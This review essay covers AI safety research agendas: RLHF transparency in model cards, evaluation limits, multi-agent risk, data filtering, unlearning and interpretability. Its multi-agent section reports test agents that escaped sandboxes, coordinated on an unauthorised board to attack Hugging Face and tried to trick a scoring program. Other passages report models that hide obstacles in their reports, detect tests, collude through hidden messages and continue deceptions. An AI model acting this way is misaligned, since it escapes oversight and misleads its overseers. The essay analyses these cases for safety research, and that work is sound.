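| Reward model | The loss function and the treatment of disagreement | Helps others analyse how badly the model misrepresents people's judgments | Not found |
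| Reward model | Test results, including deliberate attacks | Suggests problems from a misaligned reward model | Not found |
| Policy | Test results, including deliberate attacks and risky abilities such as deception | Suggests problems from a misaligned policy | Disclosed |
| Oversight | Internal and external audits and attack exercises | Provides accountability and reveals identified risks | Disclosed |
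| Oversight | Expected risks and likely failures | Provides accountability | Disclosed |
| Oversight | Plans to monitor and correct failures after release | Supports safety once people are using the model | Partly disclosed |

Anthropic discloses far more about the finished model than about the feedback used to train it. The card runs to more than 190 pages, and about one of them covers training data and crowd workers. Anthropic names some of its cleaning methods and the broad types of data it used, including public web pages, private datasets and text generated by other models, but does not give the proportions of each type.

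Anthropic also says that it finds crowd workers through outside platforms to help with "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". It works only with platforms that share its standards on pay and working conditions. Those standards cover how the workers are treated, but not whether they represent the model's users or can judge difficult answers, which were the concerns behind the 2023 paper's request.

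The missing information would help outsiders explain a model's faults. For example, Anthropic reports a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Evaluators who prefer confident answers could have caused this, but so could other parts of training. Data on evaluators' choices and tests of any reward model would help an outsider identify the cause.

This imbalance appears in more than one release. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 card of November 2025 already had short sections on training data and crowd workers. A year later, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) found no meaningful change in the training summary for Anthropic's newest models.

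OpenAI's documents have a similar emphasis. The *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) describes the training data for GPT-5.2 as public internet material, data from partners, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provided or generated, which partially discloses the first item. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about one page on data and training, which leaves little room for the seven items on feedback and reward models. Its more than 60 pages on safety tests include outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, so the policy tests and external audits count as disclosed.

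OpenAI also publishes some unflattering results. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes the company's finding that two newer models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from reports on their work.

The 2023 list covers human evaluators in detail but has no item for the choice of an AI evaluator or the instructions given to it. A company that relied mainly on AI feedback could answer every question about human evaluators and still leave out most of what shaped its model.

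### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request. The documentation must cover the training process, key design choices, the origin of the data, test results and what the model is designed to optimise for. The last item is close to the 2023 paper's question about the reward model's loss function. Providers of models with systemic risk must also describe their adversarial testing and any alignment or finetuning. Regulators can therefore see more than the public, which receives a summary of the training content. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) is one such summary, for Opus 5.

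California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. These duties overlap with the 2023 paper's items on risky abilities, audits and expected risks, but do not cover reward models or how human evaluators are selected. Anthropic says it has one compliance framework for both the California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Neither the law nor the code specifically requires developers to report how often human evaluators agreed with each other.

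Similar ideas were already circulating, so the overlap is not evidence that lawmakers used the list. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 proposal for regular reports on the rewards used in reinforcement learning. They also note that the US Federal Trade Commission had asked OpenAI similar questions in a July 2023 investigation. The commission was responding to problems with ChatGPT, whereas Casper and colleagues wanted companies to provide the information before problems occurred.

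### Objections to disclosure

One objection is that publishing technical details could help other people build dangerous models or misuse existing ones. Casper and colleagues reply that a company can often describe a safety measure without explaining how to implement it, and can give sensitive details privately to auditors. This is a reasonable answer for measures such as protections against data poisoning, where full disclosure could help an attacker.

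Companies may also regard their feedback methods as trade secrets. The 2023 paper does not address this concern separately, but private auditing would help here too, since an auditor can agree to keep information confidential. However, other researchers would learn less about RLHF, and Casper and colleagues consider improving those researchers' understanding the most relevant reason for transparency. For example, an auditor might confirm that a company measured agreement between evaluators, but nobody else could study why the evaluators disagreed.

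Disclosed information can also be misleading or wrong. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi reviewed the 217-page safety report for Google's newest model and complained that Google had changed the older model it used for comparison so that the new one always came out ahead. He thought the clearest case was sycophancy.

An honest assessment can also become outdated quickly. In July 2026, Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk from Opus 5 as very low. By September, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead, because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

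Casper and colleagues ask for reports on external audits. They also mention two possible policies, mandatory audits and a ban on releasing models that fail critical standards, but leave the details to later work. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), three outside organizations (the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR) tested the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release.

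But both versions produced text saying they might be in a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. Outside auditors who use similar tests have the same problem, so a company's own evaluation and an independent audit could both miss the same fault.

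## The 2024 paper: understanding what language models can do

What audits and disclosure can reveal about a model is limited by how well people understand it. Engineers can vouch for a bridge under loads it has never carried because they know from physics how steel behaves. Anwar and colleagues argue that no comparable theory existed for LLMs in 2024, and that tests alone may not be enough for systems whose abilities can appear unexpectedly. They therefore begin with seven challenges in understanding LLMs, then turn to methods for building them and to their effects on society.

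### How the paper is organised

Anwar and colleagues explain why each of the 18 challenges in the 2024 paper matters, review existing work on it, divide it into smaller problems and end with research questions. They list 213 questions on the project's website.

| Group | Challenge | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific understanding (67) | In-context learning | 7 |
| | Estimating and understanding capabilities | 14 |
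| | Effects of scale | 18 |
| | Reasoning | 7 |
| | Agents | 6 |
| | Multi-agent safety | 9 |
| | Safety-performance trade-offs | 6 |
| Development and deployment methods (63) | Misaligned pretraining | 8 |
| | Limits of finetuning | 8 |
| | Confounded and biased evaluations | 13 |
| | Interpreting and explaining models | 17 |
| | Jailbreaks and prompt injections | 11 |
| | Poisoning and backdoors | 6 |
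| Sociotechnical challenges (83) | Choice of values | 13 |
| | Malicious use | 14 |
| | Untrustworthy systems | 7 |
| | Socioeconomic effects | 14 |
| | Governance | 35 |

The journal version has 214 numbered questions, mainly because it adds a question about what a model can learn from its prompt. These counts are a poor guide to importance, because many entries contain two or three questions, and Anwar and colleagues do not rate them the way the 2021 paper rated its problems. They encourage readers to choose the ones that suit them.

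They favoured clear problems that were ready for research, and they say in their discussion of limitations that they concentrated on imminent and relatively undisputed challenges. They therefore left out potentially severe dangers that experts still argue about, and refer readers to other work on those. This selection rule makes sense for a student choosing a thesis topic, who could otherwise spend years on a disputed problem that turns out not to exist. It is less suitable for a government deciding what to prepare for, since experts may not agree about a danger until it has done some harm.

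The focus on LLMs also excludes image generators, biological models, recommender systems and robots. Anwar and colleagues omit several more general areas of research too, including the mathematical study of agency and attempts to build provably safe AI systems. They describe 13 of the 18 challenges as fully technical, and concede that putting social questions in a separate chapter makes technical and social questions look less connected than they are. For example, how cautious a medical chatbot should be depends partly on whether its users are doctors.

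### In-context learning

In-context learning is an LLM's ability to learn a task from its prompt without any change to its parameters. If a prompt contains "sea: mer, dog: chien, house:", the model will probably continue with "maison". This ability makes LLMs flexible, but it also lets a long prompt produce behaviour that the developer never saw in testing.

One explanation is that the model matches patterns it learned in training. On this account, it has already learned French vocabulary and processed many word lists, so the examples only indicate which familiar task to perform. There is some direct evidence for this, as researchers have found small sets of components inside LLMs that carry a compact representation of the task, which triggers the behaviour. But pattern-matching theories mostly cover learning from examples, and they explain less about learning from feedback or about tasks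 unlike anything in the training data.

The rival explanation is learned optimisation, also called mesa-optimisation. Training may have built a learning procedure into the model's fixed parameters, which the model then runs on whatever the prompt contains. Suppose a prompt gives the pairs 1 → 3 and 2 → 6 and asks what goes with 4. The procedure could assume a rule of the form y = wx, start at w = 0, and repeatedly adjust w to reduce the errors:

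w_new = w − 0.1 × [(w·1 − 3)·1 + (w·2 − 6)·2]

w goes from 0 to 1.5, then 2.25, then 2.625, and approaches 3. The answer for 4 therefore goes from 0 to 6, then 9, then 10.5, and approaches 12. This is gradient descent, the same general method developers use to train the model, but here w is a temporary quantity that the model computes from the prompt.

Such a procedure would fit inside an LLM. Anwar and colleagues cite a proof that a transformer (the kind of neural network behind most LLMs) with 2L layers can carry out L steps of gradient descent on a small network. In experiments, transformers trained on simple statistical problems behave roughly as if they were doing this. Researchers still disagree about the details. Even for problems as simple as fitting a line, some find gradient descent and others find a faster method related to Newton's. Nobody had shown that a model trained to predict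 ordinary text learns to do either.

One way to compare the explanations is to give a model misleading examples. Suppose a prompt labels enthusiastic film reviews "negative" and hostile ones "positive". A model that uses the examples only to recognise a familiar task should keep labelling reviews normally, while a model that learns from them should reverse its labels. In larger models, the prompt overrides earlier knowledge more often. This is some evidence for real learning, but it is not decisive, because reversing labels could itself be a familiar pattern. Each explanation may also be correct for different tasks.

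The answer matters for safety. If prompts only select behaviour learned in training, a developer could limit what prompts can do by controlling the training data, but that would not be enough if prompts can teach new behaviour. Alignment researchers also worry about learned optimisation because a learned optimiser might pursue an objective its developers did not choose. The existing experiments are weak evidence of that danger, since the "objective" in them is only to fit a few numbers in the prompt.

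#### Can a prompt make a model do anything?

Theorists have also asked whether a suitable prompt could make one fixed model imitate any function. A model M is a *universal approximator in context* if, for every continuous function f and every margin of error ε > 0, some prompt p gives

|M(p, x) − f(x)| < ε  for every input x in a given range

An early proof required a model so large that it already contained every possible function, but a later one showed that a relatively small model is enough. Anwar and colleagues conclude that a model of realistic size could be impossible to safeguard through finetuning, because some prompt would always bring back the unwanted behaviour.

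This does not show that any existing chatbot is such a model. The theorists set the parameters by hand, and it is unclear whether ordinary training would produce anything similar. The proofs also depend on attention, the part of a transformer that relates different pieces of its input, so they don't apply to every kind of network.

The prompts in the later proof are also unrealistically long, which is hard to avoid. If a model has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, or 2¹⁷, each token in the prompt can carry at most 17 bits of information. A prompt that specifies an arbitrary table of a million yes-or-no answers must therefore contain at least 1,000,000/17, or about 59,000, tokens, and anyone able to write it already has the answers. Anwar and colleagues note that a model's existing knowledge might make much shorter prompts possible, and a short prompt that unlocked dangerous knowledge would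 be a more serious threat.

The result also applies only to the model itself. A company can limit prompt length or check the model's answers with a separate system. Universal approximation is therefore a good reason not to rely on finetuning alone, but it does not prove that every safeguard must fail.

### What a failed test shows

Researchers usually say that a model has an ability if it does well on tasks that seem to require it. This can mislead them because LLMs' abilities have a different "shape" from people's. GPT-4 was much worse at a counting task when the correct answer was an uncommon number such as 83 than when it was a common one such as 100, although a person who can count to 100 can also count to 83. Gemini 1.5 learned to translate English into Kalamang, a language it did not know, from teaching materials in its prompt, which might take a person several weeks.

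A single failed test is especially hard to interpret because different causes can produce the same score of zero. If a model is asked to correct a faulty program and returns another faulty program, it may be unable to correct the mistake, or it may be able to but have continued in the style of the code it was given instead of fixing it. Finetuning may also have suppressed the ability, as developers intend for some dangerous subjects. Some models can also detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

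Repeating the test may not help. Suppose the tester thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has the ability, and that a model with the ability has a 60% chance of showing it. After one failure, the probability that the model has the ability is

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 29%

If a capable model had an independent 60% chance of success on each attempt, five failures in a row would reduce the probability that the model has the ability to about 1%. But if the other 40% is instead the share of capable models in which finetuning has completely hidden the ability, those models fail every time, and the probability stays at 29% however many more failures follow the first.

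The tester therefore needs to try rewording the request, adding examples or finetuning the model. If the model then succeeds, the tester may have taught it the ability rather than revealed it. For example, a model that can add may manage multiplication if the prompt explains in great detail how to multiply by repeated addition. The difference matters for predicting what the model will do without help, but less for preventing misuse, since a malicious user could write the same prompt.

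Anwar and colleagues suggest making claims about a model's abilities more precise by stating which inputs they cover. In their notation, f|_A ≈ g means that the model f closely matches an ideal function g, such as addition, on a set of inputs A. Suppose a model correctly answers 1,000 randomly chosen sums in which both numbers are below 1,000. The tester can be 95% confident that its error rate on such sums is below about 0.3%. An error rate below that limit could still mean up to about 3,000 errors among the million possible sums, and the test gives no guarantee for larger numbers.

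Researchers could instead look inside the model and say it has an ability if any part of the network can perform the computation, even if that part is rarely active. This definition would be the most useful for finding hidden dangerous abilities, but it depends on interpretability tools that were not ready. A third approach borrows from psychology, where researchers compare many people's test results to find a few underlying factors that explain the differences. The same statistics would work on a population of models, though the factors might not correspond to anything a person would recognise as an ability.

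Tools make it even harder to determine what the model itself can do. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 tasks alone, a search tool solves none alone, and together they solve 80. Anwar and colleagues suggest borrowing ideas from game theory, such as the Shapley value, which averages what each part adds across every order in which the system could be assembled. The model gets credit for (30 + 80)/2 = 55 tasks and the tool for (50 + 0)/2 = 25. This divides the credit fairly, but the safety of the released product depends on all 80 tasks it can solve, and a developer who tests the model without the tool will find only 30.

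### Scale and reasoning

Developers can predict some effects of making models larger. As they increase a model's size, data and computing power, its average prediction error falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. Researchers have observed exponents of roughly −1/10 to −1/20. With an exponent of −1/10, doubling the resources cuts the reducible part of the error by about 7%, and cutting that part in half takes about 1,000 times the resources. With an exponent of −1/20, cutting it in half takes about a million times the resources. Theorists have proposed at least three explanations for these curves, but none properly covers the usual practice of increasing model size and data together.

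Particular abilities are much harder to predict, and some seem to appear suddenly. One reason may be that these abilities combine several simpler skills. If a task has ten steps and the model must get all of them right, its chance of success is p¹⁰, where p is its success rate on each step. As p increases from 50% to 80%, 90% and 99%, success on the whole task rises from 0.1% to 11%, 35% and 90%.

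Some researchers argue that sudden jumps in ability come from scoring rules that give no credit for partial success. Anwar and colleagues reply that a smoother measure helps with forecasting only if researchers can identify it before the jump. This seems right for safety, because a model that can complete nine of the ten steps in a dangerous task may be harmless until it can complete the last one. Forecasts of individual abilities had also received little testing by 2024. The studies the paper cites had tested their formulas on models trained with at most twice the resources of those used to fit them, while one proposed standard for scientific power laws requires a factor of at least a hundred.

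The evidence on reasoning was mixed in 2024. Models did well on many problems when they worked step by step, but they struggled with some unfamiliar ones and may have seen some of the test questions in training. Theory explains part of the benefit of working in steps. On standard assumptions, a transformer that answers immediately cannot solve some fairly simple problems, such as determining whether a path connects two points in any given network. A transformer that can write a number of intermediate steps polynomial in the size of the problem can in principle solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. This second result assumes suitable parameters, which training may not find.

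Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write out long workings before they answer, and these models have come close to perfect scores on several mathematics tests that were difficult for LLMs in early 2024. Training on reasoning clearly helps in mathematics, which partly answers one of the 2024 paper's questions. It is less clear how far the improvement extends to causal or social reasoning, where answers are harder to check. A test on which every leading model scores nearly 100% cannot show which model is best or how much more each can do.

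Tests of long tasks have a similar limit. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by how long skilled people take to complete the same tasks. Once a model can do most of the longest tasks in the set, the result is only a lower bound on its ability. Adding longer tasks is expensive, partly because people have to complete them too.

### From one agent to many

An LLM agent is a model with the tools and autonomy to carry out a task, for instance by running code rather than only suggesting it. Anwar and colleagues expected agents to be riskier than chatbots. Instructions in ordinary language leave a lot unsaid, so an agent can complete its task while damaging something the user forgot to mention, like the vase in the 2016 paper. Agents that keep notes may gain abilities after developers have finished testing them. In one experiment, an agent based on GPT-4 continued a deception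 after being told the deception was illegal, and tried to hide what it had done.

Showing that one agent is safe does not establish that a group is safe, partly because sensible individual choices can add up to a bad result. Suppose ten agents share a service, and an extra request is worth 1 to the agent that makes it but slows the service enough to leave every agent 0.2 worse off. Each agent gains 0.8 by making the request, but if all ten make one, each ends up with 1 − 10 × 0.2 = −1.

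Risk also grows with the number of agents. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of proposing something harmful during a task. It will pass 100 separate tests about 90% of the time, and the developer may conclude that it is safe. If 1,200 such agents each do the task independently, the chance that at least one proposes something harmful is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. If the agents can communicate, the others may then act on that proposal.

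In practice, the agents would not be independent, because many run on the same underlying model. An argument or attack that works on one will often work on the rest. Developers could make agents more varied, but Anwar and colleagues were unsure whether giving each one a different personality or set of principles in its prompt would be enough.

Groups of agents can also do things that no member can do alone. If agents divide a harmful project into small pieces, each piece may look harmless to a monitor that checks one agent at a time. Agents might also collude by hiding messages inside ordinary text. Anwar and colleagues cite experiments in which agents did this despite instructions not to. Training could favour collusion simply because sharing information improves the agents' results, even if the agents have no intention to deceive.

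Researchers have studied cooperation between simpler AI agents for years, but it is unclear how much of that work applies to LLM agents. The simpler agents usually had an explicit objective, whereas LLM agents get much of their behaviour, including many human biases, from human text.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity skills, many of the agents escaped their isolated environments and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Greenblatt's summary of the same title (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each in a separate environment, used the board. *AI Agent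 Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that about 700 of them took part in the attack and that OpenAI acknowledged no human had directed it.

The accounts differ on why the agents did it. As *Deviant Machines* (2026) explains, Hugging Face thought that an agent was looking for the test's answers. METR found that agents most often joined to learn about the scoring program, hoping to trick it. OpenAI reported that most of the agents already had the correct answer but wrote in their reasoning, mistakenly, that the scoring program also checked the method. Protecting the answers better would do little to stop agents that already had them, but clearer scoring rules might have helped.

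The incident is strong evidence that a group can magnify bad behaviour. *AI Safety* (2026) quotes an agent that acknowledged in its reasoning that such an attack was outside the task's scope, but used other agents' actions to justify its own. The LessWrong version of the *Brief independent investigation* describes another agent that concluded the activity was malicious and decided not to take part.

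It is weaker evidence that agents which are safe alone can become dangerous together, because these agents were probably not safe alone. Greenblatt writes that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes a reproduction in which nearly all the agents tried to cheat. They contacted other agents much more often when their instructions said they had been trained to collaborate, which the paper calls possible "crude evidence" about the effects of such training.

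The incident also shows the limits of test scores. If an agent can cheat, a high score doesn't establish that it has the skill the test was designed to measure. The agents also showed that they could do long, coordinated work, which a score for individual exercises would not have measured.

Anwar and colleagues deserve some credit for including multi-agent safety when most of the evidence came from simpler systems and small experiments. But their discussion of collusion focused mostly on secret messages, and the July agents used a message board that investigators could later read. OpenAI could have learned a good deal just by monitoring it.

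The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and a commenter on LessWrong objected that the company had set very restrictive terms for access. METR wants future investigators to have more time and deeper access. It also wants them to establish whether copies of a model colluded and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

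*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) suggests focusing on the agents' environment. It models the agents as a large crowd, each responding to the crowd's overall behavior, and proves that no agent attacks if one feature of the environment has a particular value. This holds whatever characteristics the model gives the agents, such as their rate of discovery or the weight they put on collective benefit. A developer could therefore make a group safer without fully understanding its members, which is appealing when that understanding is so limited. But the proof applies to real agents only if they respond to incentives roughly as the model assumes, and Anwar and colleagues had warned that LLM agents may not fit game theory's usual assumptions.

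### The cost of safety

The last of the seven challenges is to understand when making an LLM safer makes it less useful. Some researchers call this loss of usefulness the "alignment tax". Anwar and colleagues avoid the phrase because it confuses alignment with safety and suggests that a developer who accepts the loss will get an aligned model.

Measuring the trade-off requires good measures of both sides. Researchers often define safety as harmlessness, meaning that human evaluators do not consider the model's answers harmful. A model that refuses every request would score very well on that measure. The measure is also of little use for judging an agent, which could give polite answers while deleting the wrong files.

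With better measures of safety and usefulness, developers could at least rule out methods that are worse than another on both. Suppose method A scores 90 for safety and 60 for usefulness, method B scores 80 for both, and method C scores 75 and 70. Nobody should choose C over B, but the choice between A and B depends on how the model will be used. Some methods may improve both safety and usefulness. Anwar and colleagues cite evidence that Constitutional AI, a form of AI feedback, did so compared with ordinary RLHF, but they also cite researchers who think serious trade-offs are unavoidable.

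Communication between agents is a clear example of the problem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes the Hugging Face incident as dangerous, but also as days of sustained and coordinated work. It reports that a group of agents deliberately set to work on research succeeded where the team's earlier tools had not. Preventing agents from communicating would remove one route to an incident like July's, but would also give up this benefit. Allowing them to communicate only where people can monitor the messages would keep some of it. However, with 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files, as in July, people could not read everything in time without automated help.

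## The 2024 paper: training, testing and securing language models

Six of the 2024 paper's challenges concern the methods developers use to train language models, test them and protect them from misuse. Anwar and colleagues argue that none of these methods could be relied on for assurance in 2024. The table lists one question from each challenge. None of the six questions has been fully answered. "Partly answered" means that experiments have given a clear result under limited conditions.

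| Challenge | Question | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on harmful text | Can developers pretrain a model that strongly resists learning particular harmful tasks? | Partly answered: yes, for one body of knowledge in a fairly small model |
| Superficial finetuning | Can "unlearning" methods precisely remove knowledge and abilities? | Open: a leading method wore off under ordinary training |
| Confounded evaluations | How can testers find faults in a model whose training taught it to hide them? | Open |
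| Unfaithful explanations | How can researchers discover abstractions already present in a network? | Open, with no agreed test for an answer |
| Jailbreaks and prompt injection | Does resistance to one kind of attack carry over to others? | Partly answered: not reliably |
| Poisoned training data | How does a model's size affect its vulnerability? | Partly answered: size gave no protection up to 13 billion parameters |

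### Pretraining on harmful text

During pretraining, a model learns to imitate whatever text its developer supplies, including abuse, private information and instructions for crimes. To remove such text beforehand, developers had mostly used hand-written rules and narrowly trained classifiers. Anwar and colleagues think these methods cannot find all of it because harm often depends on context. For example, the same threat might appear in a novel and in a message to a real person. Simple filters have also removed too much, disproportionately deleting text by and about marginalised groups, which left models worse at the language those groups use.

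Developers can change the text instead. Adding passages about female doctors and male nurses, for example, might weaken a stereotype. This also has limits, because a model needs accurate information about history, including slavery, genocide and the fact that there were more kings than queens. Another method is to keep the harmful text but put a marker for "good" or "bad" before each passage, then have the finished model continue from the "good" marker. One team found that this labelling had to continue throughout pretraining, but the team behind Google's PaLM 2 sharply reduced toxic output by labelling only a fraction of the documents.

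Anwar and colleagues ask whether developers could pretrain a model that strongly resists learning particular harmful tasks. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to do this for biology relevant to weapons in *Deep Ignorance*. Their test questions covered related knowledge that is harmless in itself. Stephen Casper and Tomasz Korbak worked on both papers.

Their filter had two stages. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and a classifier could then judge what those documents were about. The keyword stage cleared more than 90% of documents, so filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without filtering, each on 550 billion tokens. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of documents in the main part of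 training and 9% in the final part. Using the classifier in the final part reduced the share removed there to about 5%.

The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense, but no better than chance on one version of the biology test. O'Brien and colleagues then trained them on 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models still resisted learning the subject, and withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining.

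The method does not stop a model from using information it is given. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could usually find it. A safeguard added after pretraining reduced this problem, but no defence they tested withstood the combination of further training and supplied passages. A company that runs its model on its own servers could make use of this weakness by connecting the model to a database of sensitive biology only in trusted users' sessions.

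The result is strong evidence that filtering can remove a body of knowledge, at least from a model of this size. But the attacks used less than 0.1% as much text as the original training, and a determined attacker could use more. The tests measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a harmful project. Filtering by subject is also unlikely to help much with faults such as dishonesty, which can appear in text on any subject.

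### Finetuning that leaves abilities in place

Safety finetuning is meant to replace a pretrained model's bad behavior with good behavior. Developers reward acceptable answers, look for prompts that still produce bad ones, and train the model on those as well. By 2024, several research teams had suggested that this only puts a thin wrapper around abilities the model keeps. One comparison found that finetuning changed the probabilities of a very small fraction of tokens, mostly in disclaimers and conversational phrases. But the wrapper theory does not explain every case, because another team found that finetuning sometimes added new abilities.

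Anwar and colleagues report that a small amount of further training can bring back behaviour that safety finetuning seemed to have removed. This is surprising because neural networks often lose an earlier skill when they learn a new one. LLMs resist this forgetting, partly because of their size. Anwar and colleagues ask why LLMs forget so little and whether *machine unlearning*, training intended to erase chosen knowledge, can do so precisely. A good method would work in unfamiliar situations, leave other abilities intact, and withstand both hostile prompts and later training. It should also work better than telling the model how to behave, which was still hard to beat.

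O'Brien and colleagues tested whether one such method survives later training. *Circuit breaking* alters a model so that its internal activity is scrambled when it processes a chosen subject. They picked it because an earlier comparison had found it the most resistant to tampering. They applied it to a model pretrained on unfiltered data, and at first it worked about as well as filtering. They then trained the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles, not selected for biology. The safeguard quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same.

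The articles are unlikely to have taught the model the missing biology, so the model presumably had that knowledge all along. Companies often finetune downloadable models on their own documents, which could accidentally remove a safeguard like this. The experiment supports the view that suppressing knowledge is much less durable than never teaching it, but it covered only one family of methods and one subject, so it does not show that unlearning is impossible.

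A model can also learn the wrong rule from finetuning. Suppose a developer finds 50 prompts that get a model to help with fraud, and all of them mention banks. After training on these examples, the model might refuse to help with fraud or refuse to discuss banks. Both rules fit all 50 examples, and the one about banks may be easier to learn. Anwar and colleagues ask whether developers could avoid this by supervising each step of a model's reasoning, or by *latent adversarial training*, in which the developer provokes bad behaviour by disturbing the model's internal activity, then trains the model not to produce it. The developer doesn't have to find a prompt that causes the behaviour.

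O'Brien and colleagues added latent adversarial training to circuit breaking. This made the model more resistant to some hostile prompts, but overall the combination did about as well as circuit breaking alone, and its protection also wore off during training on encyclopedia articles.

Developers therefore have little basis for predicting how far the effects of finetuning will extend. Training in English, for instance, often carries over to other languages but sometimes does not. In one study of reward models that Anwar and colleagues cite, accuracy on familiar data did not predict accuracy on new kinds of data, and neither did including a few examples of the new kind in training. Developers also cannot use finetuning to target an ability nobody knows about. Compressing a model might remove obscure abilities along with other detail, and a compressed version of GPT-4 did seem to have lost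 much of one, but a developer would not know which other abilities the model had lost.

### Tests that measure something else

A test is supposed to indicate how a model will behave in use, but the score can be too low if the testers write poor prompts. For example, GPT-4's accuracy on a set of difficult mathematics problems rose from 53.9% to 84.3% when researchers changed the prompts and let it run code.

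A score can also be too high because the test questions were in the training data, which researchers call *contamination*. Suppose 20% of a test's questions were in a model's training data, and the model gets 95% of those right but only 50% of the others. Its score is

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 50% = 59%

so it will rank above a better model that scores 55% on questions it has never met.

Anwar and colleagues cite evidence of contamination, in which test questions appear in a model's training data. On two websites of programming and mathematics problems, GPT-4 did better on the more popular problems, but only among those published before its training data ended. Contamination is hard to prevent because questions spread across the internet. Excluding the websites that supplied the questions for MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, reduced its contamination by only 1.5%. Paraphrased and translated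 questions are even harder to find. Test makers can add an identifying string to their files, keep the questions on a private server or put them in a password-protected archive. Anwar and colleagues ask how well these precautions work.

A test can mislead even if it was not in the model's training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest of the four answers on their original biology test would score 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. They had trained their unfiltered model only until it scored 50%, so that score was little evidence of knowledge. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a second version in which the model rates each answer separately.

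Even these versions may not have removed every shortcut. The researchers added a large set of deliberately false biology documents to the training data, hoping to reduce the filtered models' knowledge further, but the models' scores often went up. False documents should not teach correct facts, so the researchers suspected that exposure to biological language helped the models exploit patterns in the test. Anwar and colleagues had also asked whether added synthetic text can offset harmful data. This attempt failed, but the researchers suspected that better documents might work.

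Using another model to mark the answers is cheap but introduces new biases. These models tend to give higher marks to longer answers, answers in certain positions, and their own answers. Human markers have the weaknesses that the 2023 paper describes. Most testing is in English, so it can miss faults that appear in other languages. ChatGPT, for example, produced gender stereotypes when translating into Bengali, Farsi and Turkish.

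The most difficult question in this group is how to find faults that a model's training has concealed. Developers may cause this unintentionally. A model trained until it passes a simple test for stereotypes may learn to pass that kind of test but keep the stereotypes. Anwar and colleagues report that ChatGPT seemed unbiased in simple tests but showed strong biases in more complex tasks. To find such faults, they suggest giving the model a different persona, altering the facts of a familiar problem, or generating new tests automatically.

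Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell when it is in a test, makes the problem worse. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had shown signs of it. If a model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary conversations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests, testers will see it misbehave in 1% of cases, a fifth of the true rate. More tests of the same kind would only make them more confident in the wrong figure. If the model writes that it may be in a test, testers at least know to be careful, but it could also recognise a test without saying so.

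Anwar and colleagues also object that proposals for scalable oversight, such as debate, leave important details unspecified. Most of these proposals rely on dividing a task into smaller parts, but many real tasks do not divide neatly. The proposals are also hard to verify. If a system trained in one of these ways seems to be misbehaving, its supervisor has to decide whether it has gone wrong or is right for reasons the supervisor does not understand.

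### Looking inside a model

Because tests can mislead, developers want evidence about how a model reaches its answers. Interpretability researchers look for *abstractions*, which describe what a network does without unimportant detail. The wrong abstraction can give a convincing but false explanation. Early researchers often treated individual neurons as the natural units, but one neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

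A likely reason is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Suppose two neurons have to represent three features. The network can give each feature a direction in the plane, with the three directions 120° apart:

v₁ = (1, 0),  v₂ = (−½, √3/2),  v₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

When only the first feature is present, the activity is v₁. Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. If the network ignores negative values, it correctly detects only the first feature. But the first neuron helps represent all three features, so it has no single meaning. The arrangement works only if the features rarely occur together. When all three are present, the directions cancel and the network detects nothing.

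Researchers can train another network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate such mixtures. It often finds features that people can understand, but it can be orders of magnitude larger than the model it is meant to explain. Researchers also have to assemble the features into circuits, the parts of the network that perform a particular task. A network with 100 connections has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sets of connections. One automatic method starts with the whole network, tests the connections one at a time, and deletes each one that the model can do the task without. That takes about 100 steps for this network, but it can overlook a backup component that becomes active only when the main one fails. According to Anwar and colleagues, researchers had explained more than 95% of the variation in a model's behaviour only for toy problems, such as arithmetic with remainders.

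The abstractions may also be unfamiliar to people. Researchers studying AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human, extracted concepts that do not appear in human games. They taught these concepts to expert players, who understood them but struggled to learn the ones that conflicted with accepted ideas about good play. The method depended heavily on AlphaZero's design, so it is not a general way to study language models.

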